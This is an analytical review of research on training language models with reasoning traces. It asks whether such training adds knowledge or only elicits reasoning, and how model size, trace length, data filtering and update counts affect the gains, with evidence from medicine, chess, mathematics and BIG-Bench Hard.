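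Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main obstacle. Their best example is a question that requires knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 traces reasoned longest and answered incorrectly. The same model trained on 23,000 traces answered correctly, as did the larger model. This fits their explanation, but nobody checked whether the first model had stored the fact and failed to recall it, so the 23,000 traces may have taught the fact or only made it easier to retrieve.

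*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tries to score the two separately. GPT-4o divides each response into steps, extracts the factual claim in each and compares it with medical textbooks. The share of steps that agree is the knowledge index. The measure of reasoning is information gain, meaning how much each step makes the correct answer less surprising to an untreated Qwen2.5-7B. With PPL for perplexity (a measure of surprise) and t for the number of steps, it is the average of the drops PPL₀ − PPL₁, PPL₁ − PPL₂ and so on. The middle terms cancel, leaving

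information gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

A response that reaches the same confidence in twice as many steps therefore scores half as much. The paper reports that fine-tuning lowered information gain by 38.9% on average. Longer responses may explain some of this drop.

The study trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 40,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. One was the base model Qwen2.5-7B. The other, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, mostly on mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the base model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests and the distilled model 38.1%. The two had similar information gain (2.35 and 2.25), but the base model had a higher knowledge index (63.4, against 56.5). Practice in long reasoning had evidently not made up for weaker medical knowledge. The distillation may not have caused this weakness, because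 DeepSeek built the distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had been through specialized mathematical pre-training.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between the knowledge index and accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to rest on four trained models (the two above and the same two after additional reinforcement learning).

In the paper's most interesting result, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised the base model's knowledge index from 49.7 to 60.2, although the model received no worked solutions. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to avoid reasoning that contained false claims. If so, training on reasoning improved its use of facts it already had.

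### Chess

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to chess, which general models see little of in pre-training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 puzzle positions, each with a list of the legal moves. One reward counted only the best move, while another gave partial credit based on a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. Partial credit generally worked better, but every model stopped improving at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. Chess models rated at 1800 Elo, a strong club player's level, solve 66.5%.

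Hwang and colleagues tested whether the models had enough chess knowledge but didn't know how to reason with it. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 traces from OpenAI's o3 model that compared candidate moves and explained the choice. Both then wrote much fuller analyses, but after reinforcement learning they performed no better than they had without the fine-tuning, and Llama performed worse.

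Two further tests suggested a more basic problem. Given a position and one to five moves, the base and Instruct versions of every model scored 0.0% at writing down the resulting position. The Instruct versions chose the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, about the same as chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the chess knowledge that reinforcement learning would need to build on. The report on *Ring-Zero* (2026), a project that applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, makes the same claim more generally, calling pre-trained knowledge "a rigid upper bound".

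The models probably lack a procedure more than a set of facts. They have almost certainly read the rules of chess, which are short, but they can't apply them to a position in compact notation. The experiment also didn't test a model that had first studied more chess, so it can't show that more study would have raised the plateau.

Other work suggests that it might. Hwang and colleagues cite ChessLLM, a language model that reached an Elo of 1788 after training on 20 billion tokens of complete games, about 3,000 times as much text as 800 long traces. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found that fine-tuning a model to predict the best move made later reinforcement learning effective. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the leading open reasoning models at chess, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose.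 Training on sequences of several moves produced similar playing strength and more consistent reasoning.

Parameter count was not the obstacle either, at least at this level. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports a 4-billion-parameter model that solved more puzzles than any other open model in its comparison. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the model's training traces with the help of symbolic chess expertise, and the model outperformed Gemini-3-Flash. Traces can therefore bring in outside knowledge when they are deliberately written to include it. Hwang and colleagues' 1,000 traces contained o3's analysis of particular positions, which provides much less chess knowledge.

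### Long traces in two Polish models

Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, fine-tuned two Polish models on 22,571 problems in mathematics, programming and science, too many to count as cheap elicitation. The design is still useful because several versions of the training set had the same questions and answers but different reasoning. The reasoning averaged under 3,000 tokens in the detailed version and about 10,000 in the lengthy one.

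| Accuracy (%) | Polish reasoning test | English reasoning test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B-instruct, untreated | 31.6 | 17.2 | 49.4 |
| PLLuM-8B-instruct, detailed traces | 37.4 | 9.4 | 51.3 |
| PLLuM-8B-instruct, lengthy traces | 30.9 | 7.0 | 34.9 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.6-Instruct, untreated | 62.4 | 52.1 | 78.1 |
| Bielik-11B-v2.6-Instruct, detailed traces | 67.1 | 53.7 | 79.2 |
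| Bielik-11B-v2.6-Instruct, lengthy traces | 70.1 | 59.9 | 77.1 |

Training on long traces improved the 11-billion-parameter model's scores on both reasoning tests, although its overall average fell slightly. It hurt the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly in reading comprehension and following instructions, but barely changed its score on the Polish reasoning test. The smaller model's English reasoning score fell to between 7.0 and 9.4 after every version of the training, including one that used summaries of about 400 tokens, so trace length can't explain that loss.

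Langner and colleagues attribute the contrast to model size, but the two models also come from different families. PLLuM derives from Llama 3.1 and Bielik from Mistral, and Bielik already scored twice as high as PLLuM on the Polish reasoning test before this training. PLLuM was also trained with a peak learning rate nearly six times higher. Both runs had a length limit of 8,192 tokens, but the average long example, including its question and answer, had more than 10,600. The limit probably cut off many examples before the answer, which may harm a weak model more than a strong one.

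The study also provides little evidence about what happens when a model doesn't know a language, because both models had additional pre-training on Polish text. Its results do give another sign that reasoning training can help a model use its knowledge. In the science part of the Polish test, PLLuM improved with every version of the traces, from 47.9% to as much as 61.6%, although only the short summaries helped it in mathematics.

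### Telling missing facts from missing reasoning

The most direct test is to give the model the necessary facts in the prompt and measure its performance before and after the treatment. If the treatment helps only when the facts are there, the model lacked knowledge. If the facts alone are enough, it could already reason well enough without the treatment. Retrieval, where a search system finds the facts, works the same way, but it may fetch the wrong passage.

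Huang and colleagues' results come close to this test. PubMedQA pairs each question with a research abstract, which supplies much of the relevant information. After 1,000 traces, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on it, at 77.5% and 77.6%. On MedQA, which supplies no such text, they were 12.5 points apart. The smaller model's main weakness may therefore be a lack of factual knowledge. But PubMedQA asks only for yes, no or maybe, and it might be too simple to reveal a difference in reasoning. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* found that accuracy on PubMedQA correlates much more strongly with the knowledge index (0.897) than with information gain (0.465). That is odd if the abstract provides the facts. The index may partly measure whether a model writes true statements, regardless of where it gets them.

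Comparing fields is a rougher approach. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured how much reasoning changed the scores of 15 models in 13 fields. Mathematics was among the three fields with the largest gains for all 15 models, physics for 14 and chemistry for 12. In fields that depend more on knowledge, reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Chemistry also involves many facts, so it probably ranks high because many of its exam questions are calculations.

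The losses in knowledge-heavy fields seem to contradict Calderon and colleagues, who found that reasoning improves recall, but a difference between the tests might explain this. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where the model only has to recognize the answer, and Calderon and colleagues had found that models often recognize facts they can't produce. Reasoning therefore has less to recover on such an exam, and it can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

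A model can also do poorly in an unfamiliar field simply because it fails to format its answers correctly. *Cell-o1* (2025) trains models to label the cell types in a batch of single-cell data. Reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress when it started from a model that had only been pre-trained, because the model made so many formatting errors and wrong labels that it earned almost no reward. Fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning gave the model a workable start. The wrong labels could reflect a lack of biological knowledge, but it is hard to judge what a model knows when it can't produce a valid answer.

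Continued pre-training offers a more controlled test. In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning and looked for short phrases that appeared mostly in failed attempts. For weak models on grade-school mathematics, these included "let's recheck". For stronger models on broader problems, they were often names of operations, such as "the inverse of A". Wang and Chen then searched pre-training data for passages containing the phrases, trained the original model on 35 million tokens of them, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. As a control, they trained on an equal amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

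The targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 settings on mathematics and general knowledge. The gains were small, however, and never more than 2.6 points above a model without the extra pre-training, when repeated runs of the same set-up varied by about one point. Individual phrases changed far more:

| Model | Phrase | Attempts that succeeded, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | "the inverse of A" | 0% of 56 | 49.9% of 2,219 |
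| Qwen3-4B | "Then, the derivative of" | 0% of 44 | 62.1% of 335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | "use Coulomb's" | 0% of 212 | 22.6% of 997 |
| OLMo2-1B | "Let's recheck" | 5.6% of 591 | 6.3% of 2,166 |

Wang and Chen conclude that a small amount of text can supply a missing operation because the operation has a definite correct procedure. Rechecking helps only if the model can also identify what went wrong, and the retrieved passages don't teach that. The typical search phrase for OLMo2-1B matched 57,000 documents in part of its training data, so the model had not lacked exposure.

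The jump from 0% to about half overstates the gain. Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" 40 times as often afterwards, so it was probably using the phrase on easier problems too, and its average over eight benchmarks rose only from 44.0 to 44.7. Most of the phrases also relate to skills rather than facts, though Coulomb's law comes closest to a missing fact. The later training, as with the mid-trained Llama models, was reinforcement learning rather than a few hundred demonstrations.

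Continued pre-training can damage a finished model even as it adds knowledge. Before any reinforcement learning, 35 million targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average from 37.5 to 40.5, but a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8. Training on 35 million tokens of random text lowered the model's average by 4.1 points. Without a neutral-text control, researchers could easily mistake that damage for proof that the missing facts didn't matter.

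## Model size when the training examples stay the same

Extra pre-training changes what a model has learned but not its size. To test the effect of size, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 Instruct models on LIMO's 800 examples, using the same recipe for each. The models have 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters (3B to 72B in their names).

### The LIMO and s1 examples in smaller models

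After training, the 3B model scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, the 32B model 63.3% and the 72B model 68.3%. Each model attempted each of the thirty problems four times, so the 3B model got 3 of 120 answers right. The 72B model got only six more right than the 32B model, which could easily be chance. On MATH-500, the two largest models scored about the same, with 95.6% for the 32B and 94.8% for the 72B. Ye and colleagues suggest that returns to size may be diminishing, but both models were so close to full marks that MATH-500 could hardly have shown a difference between them.

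At this end of the range, adding examples raised scores as much as adding parameters. The 32B model's AIME score rose from 57.5 with 400 examples to 69.6 with 2,000, slightly above the 72B model's score with 800.

These are all final scores, and larger models also start from higher scores. Ye and colleagues give a score before training only for the 32B model, which gained 46.8 points on AIME. The 3B model gained at most 2.5 points on AIME and may have lost some, so it effectively did not clear the gain threshold there. The 72B model may well have gained less than the 32B model, despite its higher final score. On MATH-500, a gain is possible at every size.

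The s1 models provide limited evidence about the effect of size. Muennighoff and colleagues released them on Hugging Face under the name simplescaling, including small ones trained on a later version of their thousand traces, generated by DeepSeek-R1. They report that the 32B version scores 56.7 on AIME 2024 and 95.4 on MATH-500, but their page for *s1.1-1.5B* gives no scores. They mark it "Not evaluated" and recommend the 32B model instead.

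A separate paper, *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three variants of the s1 data. After training on the S1-random variant, the model scored 22.0 on AIME 2024, averaged over 20 answers per problem. This paper also omits the score before training, but *Seirênes* reported 10.2 for the untreated model. If the two set-ups are comparable, training on a thousand traces roughly doubled the score. Memorized problems are an unlikely explanation, because the model also scored 22.0 on AIME 2025, which came out after Qwen2.5. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model that gains on AIME from this kind of training is therefore probably somewhere between 3B and 7B.

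### The learnability gap in ten students

Li and colleagues tested more model sizes. They used QwQ-32B-Preview to generate long reasoning traces for 7,500 MATH problems and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to generate short ones. They then trained ten Instruct models separately on each set, for two passes. The learnability gap is a student's average score after training on long traces minus its average score after training on short ones. The averages cover MATH, GSM8K, AIME 2024, the 40-problem AMC 2023 and the 675-problem OlympiadBench.

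A second comparison replaced the long and short traces with solutions from a large teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a small one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A positive large-teacher gap means the student did better when trained on the large teacher's solutions.

| Student | After long traces | After short traces | Learnability gap | Same gap without AIME and AMC | Large-teacher gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
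| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | −5.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | −8.6 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | −2.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | +5.4 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 | +1.6 |
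| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | +1.1 | +4.3 |

(The fifth column is the plain average of the gaps on the three larger tests. Rounding explains small mismatches elsewhere.)

The learnability gap changes sign between 3B and 7B for Qwen, and between 3B and 8B for Llama. Li and colleagues conclude that small models do better with short traces and large ones with long traces.

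The averages give AIME and AMC as much weight as tests with hundreds or thousands of questions. One AIME problem moves a student's average by 0.67 points, and one AMC problem moves it by 0.5. At Qwen2.5-7B, two extra AIME problems account for 1.33 of the 1.72 points. The repeated AIME runs described earlier show that differences of that size are common by chance. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, so rerunning the same test would give nearly the same result. The result is still uncertain, because a slightly different training run could change which problems the model solves.

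Leaving out the two small tests doesn't change any sign in the column, but it almost eliminates the 7B model's advantage from long traces. The losses at 1.5B and 3B are too large to blame on a few questions. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the 3B Qwen model scored 56.2 after training on long traces and 61.0 after training on short ones, a difference of about 240 problems. For Qwen, long traces seem worse than short ones up to 3B, about equal at 7B, and better from 14B.

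The sign change in Llama has a different weakness. After training on short traces, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.5, lower than the 33.1 of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. After training on solutions from the large and small Qwen teachers, the 8B model averaged only about 25 with either, while the 3B model averaged 32.8 and 31.2, respectively. The 8B model is unlikely to have been the weaker of the two before training, so the training probably damaged it, and long traces may have damaged it less than short ones.

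The large-teacher gap changes sign at a smaller student size and less clearly. At 0.5B, five AMC problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.5-point gap. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pairs of teachers, one from Google's Gemma-2 family and one from the Llama family. The 1.5B Qwen student did slightly worse with the larger Gemma-2 teacher and slightly better with the larger Llama teacher, while the 3B student did the opposite. Only the 0.5B Qwen student and the 1B Llama student did better with the smaller teacher in all three pairs, often by less than a point. Students of 7B and above were larger than the small Qwen teacher, so a large positive gap there mostly confirms that a model gains little from imitating a weaker one.

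The table covers only Instruct models. Small base models had wider gaps than their Instruct versions, so the gap for base models may change sign at a larger size. Parameter count can't explain why the base models' gaps were wider, because a base model and its Instruct version have the same number of parameters.

### Mixing long and short traces

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called Mix Distillation. Mix-Long combines one part long traces with four parts short ones, and Mix-Large uses the same ratio of large-teacher to small-teacher solutions. They chose a 20% share of long or large-teacher examples because it gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct its best average score. They argue that the mixture stays closer to what a small model would write itself, which makes the harder examples easier to learn from.

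The 3B Qwen model averaged 45.9 with Mix-Long and 45.8 with Mix-Large, compared with 43.4 with short traces alone and 40.3 with long traces alone. The 3B Llama model averaged 35.1 with Mix-Long and 34.7 with Mix-Large, up from 33.1 with short traces. The Qwen model's answers averaged 1,249 tokens after training with Mix-Long, compared with 576 after short traces and 3,385 after long traces. In one example, the model trained only on long traces repeated the same reasoning without ever stopping, while the Mix-Long model considered an alternative once and reached the right answer.

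### Adding the scores before training

None of these comparisons includes the student model before it was trained on traces. Li and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "improves about 15 points", but this is its advantage over the same model trained on short traces, which is 13.7 points in their table.

Kajitsuka and colleagues added this comparison, using the released data and code and the six Qwen students from 0.5B to 32B, and found that most configurations made the student worse. They think one likely reason is that recent Instruct models already reason well, so imitating a teacher's solutions to MATH problems can disrupt their reasoning more than it improves it. Possible mechanisms they list are forgetting, a mismatch in style, and teacher solutions that are worse than the student's original instruction data. They leave open which of these matters.

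Their mathematics results appear only as charts, but published scores for the untreated models allow a rough check. The scores for the three smaller models come from *Effective Learning for Small Reasoning Models* (2025), and the 32B model's score comes from Ye and colleagues.

| Student | MATH-500, untreated | MATH, after short traces | MATH, after long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 31.4 | 31.5 | 23.0 |
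| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 51.2 | 52.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.4 | 82.3 | 84.8 |

The untreated models' scores come from the 500-problem selection and use different prompts, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. Still, the two smallest models seem to have scored 8 to 10 points lower after training on long traces, and about the same after training on short ones. The 7B model, the size at which the learnability gap turns positive, appears to have dropped about 7 points with either kind of trace. Only the 32B model seems to have improved.

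Other evidence also suggests a gain at 32B. The short traces came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the 32B student was training on its own correct solutions. That should change a model relatively little, which makes its score after short traces a reasonable substitute for the missing untreated score. Its average score after long traces was 13.7 points higher. On AIME, the 32B model solved 12 of the 30 problems after long traces, while Muennighoff and colleagues, who also used greedy decoding, found that the untreated model solved eight.

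*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) reports a similar result from preparing models for other experiments. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5B, 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Instruct models on the first stage of the Light-R1 reasoning data, but kept only the fine-tuned 7B model and used the original 1.5B and 3B models instead. The fine-tuned 7B model was better on average than its original but worse on two of the tests, Minerva Math and College Math. Their choice also changed between 3B and 7B, and because they were deciding which version was worth keeping, it is closer to a gain threshold than the learnability gap is.

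The 7B model probably gained from the s1 traces and the Light-R1 data, but apparently not from the long traces on MATH problems. If so, size alone does not determine whether a model gains from long traces. The choice of problems may partly explain the difference, since the s1 and LIMO problems are hard, whereas an Instruct model of this size can already solve most of MATH.

### Which problems the students trained on

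Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved. According to Kajitsuka and colleagues, this left 5,383 of the 7,500 problems for comparing long and short traces, and 4,539 for comparing large and small teachers. They accept that the filter isolates the effect of the traces, since both students see the same problems, but they object that nobody would filter this way in practice. A stronger teacher solves more problems, including harder ones, and the filter removes that advantage.

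They measured the effect on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, by training students of 0.5B to 7B parameters with and without the filter. Without it, students of the large teacher averaged 67.95 and students of the small teacher 67.49. With it, the averages fell to 64.34 and 65.70, putting the small teacher's students ahead. The filter removed 12.7% of the large teacher's examples and 4.8% of the small teacher's. Small teachers can therefore appear better partly because of how the data was selected.

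This criticism matters less for the long-trace comparison. On BIG-Bench Hard, the filter removed about the same share of each teacher's data, and the two groups of students lost about the same number of points. Training all students on identical problems is also an advantage when studying the effect of size. However, the filter leaves out problems that only the long-reasoning teacher could solve, and long traces may help most on those.

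### How many updates the students received

Kajitsuka and colleagues also examined Mix Distillation and found that each weight update used ten times as many examples as in the methods it was meant to improve on. Because training was fixed at two passes through the data, the students trained on mixed data received a tenth as many updates, and may have suffered less damage for that reason alone.

When ordinary distillation from the large teacher used the same larger batches, it matched or beat Mix-Large on MATH-500. Most of the apparent benefit of mixing therefore came from the settings, at least in this case. The test covered only Mix-Large with a 7B student, whereas the original results came from 3B students and also included Mix-Long. Mixing long and short traces may still help at 3B, but the published comparison can't establish that.

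In the same runs, the loss was consistently smaller with fewer updates. This may help to explain why the 32B LIMO model gained so much more than any of Li and colleagues' students seems to have. Ye and colleagues trained LIMO with 15 passes over 800 examples in batches of 64, or about 190 updates. In Li and colleagues' learnability study, students below 14B made two passes over 5,383 examples in batches of 8 (two on each of four processors), or about 1,350 updates. Each model processed roughly 11,000 to 12,000 examples in total, including repeats, but the students received about seven times as many updates, at twice the learning rate. No one has run the LIMO size sweep with the learnability study's settings, or the reverse.

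Too few updates can also lower scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracked the base model Qwen2.5-14B during training on 20,000 mathematical reasoning traces. Its MATH-500 score fell from 65.7 to 52.9 in the first 20 steps, then climbed to 73.6 at step 40 and 83.5 at step 80. Stopping at step 20 instead of step 80 would have placed this model below the gain threshold instead of well above it. If the low point comes later in smaller models, a fixed training schedule could produce a size threshold that a longer schedule would remove.

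### Tasks where distillation helps small models

Because distillation mostly failed on mathematics, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where it had a better chance. They chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks such as sorting words, closing brackets in the right order and following a series of swaps between people. On the chosen tasks, the teachers beat the students before distillation by more than 30 points on average. All models received the same prompt with a few worked examples. Each task had at most 150 training traces, and the 15 tasks had fewer than 2,000 in total, which is close to the amount of data used in cheap elicitation.

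| Average over 15 tasks | Untreated | After short traces | After long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 23.3 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 34.9 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

(These are averages of the reported task scores. The untreated scores cover each whole task and the others only its test questions, which makes the gains approximate.)

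Models of all four sizes improved, the 7B model least. The long-reasoning teacher was at least as good as the short-reasoning one at every size, so the ranking did not reverse between 3B and 7B. On a task in which five people swap objects, the 0.5B model's score rose from 15.6 to 85.0 after training on long traces, so a network that small can evidently learn to carry out a multi-step procedure.

The averages hide some failures, since distillation improved students consistently on only 11 of the 15 tasks in the comparison of large and small teachers, and on 10 in the comparison of long and short traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues checked these tasks for evidence of a limit on small students. If there is one, the smallest students should do better with the weaker or shorter-reasoning teacher, and this advantage should shrink or reverse as students grow. They found this pattern on eight of the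 11 tasks for teacher size but on only two of the 10 for trace length. With Gemma-2 teachers, it appeared on one of five tasks.

Small students often do learn better from smaller teachers, as they did in eight of 11 cases. However, most of these results come from single runs on about 100 test questions, and standard deviations between repeated runs reached 12.7 points. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable sign of the pattern, but they had deliberately chosen tasks that hadn't shown it clearly. It is unknown whether the pattern would hold on the other eight.

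When a large teacher did help small students, it was often because it supplied more training examples. On the bracket task, the large teacher solved 90 training problems and the small one solved 49. Over three runs, the 1.5B student averaged 49.7 with the large teacher and 13.0 with the small one. When training was limited to the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the 1.5B student scored 12.0 with either teacher.

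These results conflict with the mathematics experiments less directly than they seem to, because the "long" traces on BIG-Bench Hard were not very long, judging by the students' answers. Students trained on them wrote an average of 339 to 449 tokens per answer, compared with 235 to 299 for students trained on short traces. The 3B model in the mathematics experiment wrote 3,385. The BIG-Bench Hard results therefore show that small models can learn from somewhat fuller reasoning, but not whether they can learn from a long chain of thought.

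The choice of tasks also favoured distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues expected it to work best where a student needs patterns it can't infer from earlier training, so some of the gain probably comes from teaching rather than elicitation. Three tasks just below the 30-point cut-off had mixed results. On a multi-step arithmetic task, long traces raised the 0.5B model's score from 27 to 83 but lowered the 7B model's from 95 to 82. On Object Counting, long traces lowered the score at every size. A model's distance from its teacher before training and the demands of the task may predict its gain better than its parameter count. The mathematics tests all fell below the cut-off, which fits their poor results.

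### Other things that change with size

In the mathematics experiments, the training method changed with model size. Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller students but used LoRA for the largest, with a learning rate ten times as high. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' version, the switch comes at 14B, the same size at which long traces begin to show a clear advantage in the Qwen family. Each student used the same method for long and short traces, so LoRA alone can't cause the gap between them, but it could affect how the gap grows with size.

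One comparison suggests that LoRA does little to protect small models from losing accuracy during fine-tuning. *Effective Learning for Small Reasoning Models* reports that the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct fell from 31.4 to 12.2 with full fine-tuning and to 14.8 with LoRA. Nobody has published the same test at 14B or 32B, where it would matter most for the learnability gap.

Knowledge also changes with size, and this is harder to correct for. The untreated Qwen2.5 7B model solves more than twice as many MATH-500 problems as the 0.5B model. It has more mathematical knowledge, makes fewer slips and gives correct solutions a higher probability, so comparing models of different sizes varies all three at once. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how pre-training data affects the gap, but the gap is much smaller for their 1.5B mathematics specialist, which suggests that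 the data does have an effect.

A newer model generation can outweigh a fourfold difference in size. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 9.2 on AIME 2024 after training on LIMO's examples, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.0 after training on S1-random. The examples differed, but both sets consisted of about a thousand long traces on hard problems. With other training, even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can score high. *AgentMath* (2025) lists OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B, which Nvidia built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at 55.5 on AIME 2024, close to the original 32B s1 model's 56.7.

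## How long reasoning traces harm small models, and what repairs it

Enough training on long traces can bring small models to high scores, but a small amount can leave them worse than before. Phi-4-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, got worse when Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, trained it separately on LIMO's examples and on s1K, the thousand traces that Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1.

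| Phi-4-Mini | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| After LIMO | 6.7 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| After s1K | 3.0 | 47.0 | 26.3 |

The losses on AIME amount to one or two problems and could be chance. On MATH-500, the model lost 14 points with LIMO and almost 25 with s1K, far more than chance can explain. Its GPQA score fell to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

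Phi-4-Mini started at 71.8 on MATH-500, close to the 75.2 of the untreated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose AIME score seems to have doubled after training on a thousand s1 traces. Xu and colleagues blame the limited capacity of small models. They may be right, but they don't give the learning rate or the number of passes over the data for these two runs, and a poor choice of either could do more harm in a small model. In *Ministral 3*, a report on small models from the French company Mistral, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) note that their 3B model was more sensitive to fine-tuning settings than their 8B and 14B models.

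### The drop and the recovery

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found similar losses across three model families and named the effect long chain-of-thought degradation. They used nine Instruct models: five from Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 14B), three from Llama (1B to 8B) and Google's Gemma-3-1B. They trained all the weights of each model on each of six sets of 8,000 to 220,000 traces, then averaged the scores on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Each trace was a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 to a different problem from a large public collection. Even the smallest set is too large to count as cheap elicitation, so the study shows what happens just beyond that range.

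After 8,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy. Even the 14B Qwen model fell from 50% to 45%. More traces reversed the loss, and larger models recovered sooner:

| Model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Well above its untreated score after 16,000 traces, and at 66% after 32,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Slightly above its untreated score after 32,000 traces |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Still below after 220,000 traces (11%, against 14% untreated) |
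| Gemma-3-1B | Still below after 220,000 traces (15%, against 24% untreated) |

The model size at which training on long reasoning traces starts to help depends on the number of traces. In the Qwen family, this threshold lay between 1.5B and 14B parameters with 16,000 traces, and between 0.5B and 1.5B with 32,000.

### Copying the habit of reflection

Luo and colleagues propose that a small model imitates the style of long reasoning before it learns to reason that way. Its answers become longer as it starts to recheck and reconsider, and each added step is another chance to make a mistake.

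To test the first part of this explanation, they measured the share of answers to MATH-500 problems that were reflective, using both a list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and the judgement of GPT-4o-mini. In the Qwen models, the share rose from under 5% to about 75% after training on only 8,000 traces. Reflective answers from the 1.5B and 3B models were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others. Harder problems may explain some of that difference, since they probably lead a model to both write and reflect more.

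*CoT-Valve* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to control the length of reasoning, found a similar sequence during training. Answers first grew much longer while accuracy improved more slowly, then became shorter as accuracy continued to rise.

For the second part, Luo and colleagues generated 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100, so that the problems would require no mathematical knowledge or choice of strategy. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy dropped by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, except for the two smallest Llama models, which had solved fewer than 20% of the problems before training. Accuracy gradually returned with more traces.

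The test holds problem difficulty constant, but it doesn't prove that length causes the errors. Fine-tuning could have damaged the model's arithmetic directly, and a model may also write more after its reasoning goes wrong.

### How errors add up, and what checking changes

Suppose an answer takes n steps, each step is independently correct with probability p, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this is 74% for a 30-step answer and 13% for a 200-step answer. For the 200-step answer to be as reliable as the 30-step answer, the error rate per step would have to fall from 1% to 0.15%.

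Self-correction can provide that improvement. If the model notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c):

| Share of errors repaired | Remaining error rate per step | Chance that a 200-step answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 85% | 0.15% | 74% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 90% |

Checking can also introduce errors. If the model repairs 85% of its mistakes but also makes one correct step in 200 wrong, its chance of a right answer falls from 74% to 27%. Long reasoning therefore helps only when the checks are accurate, and a small model may learn to check its work often before it can do so accurately.

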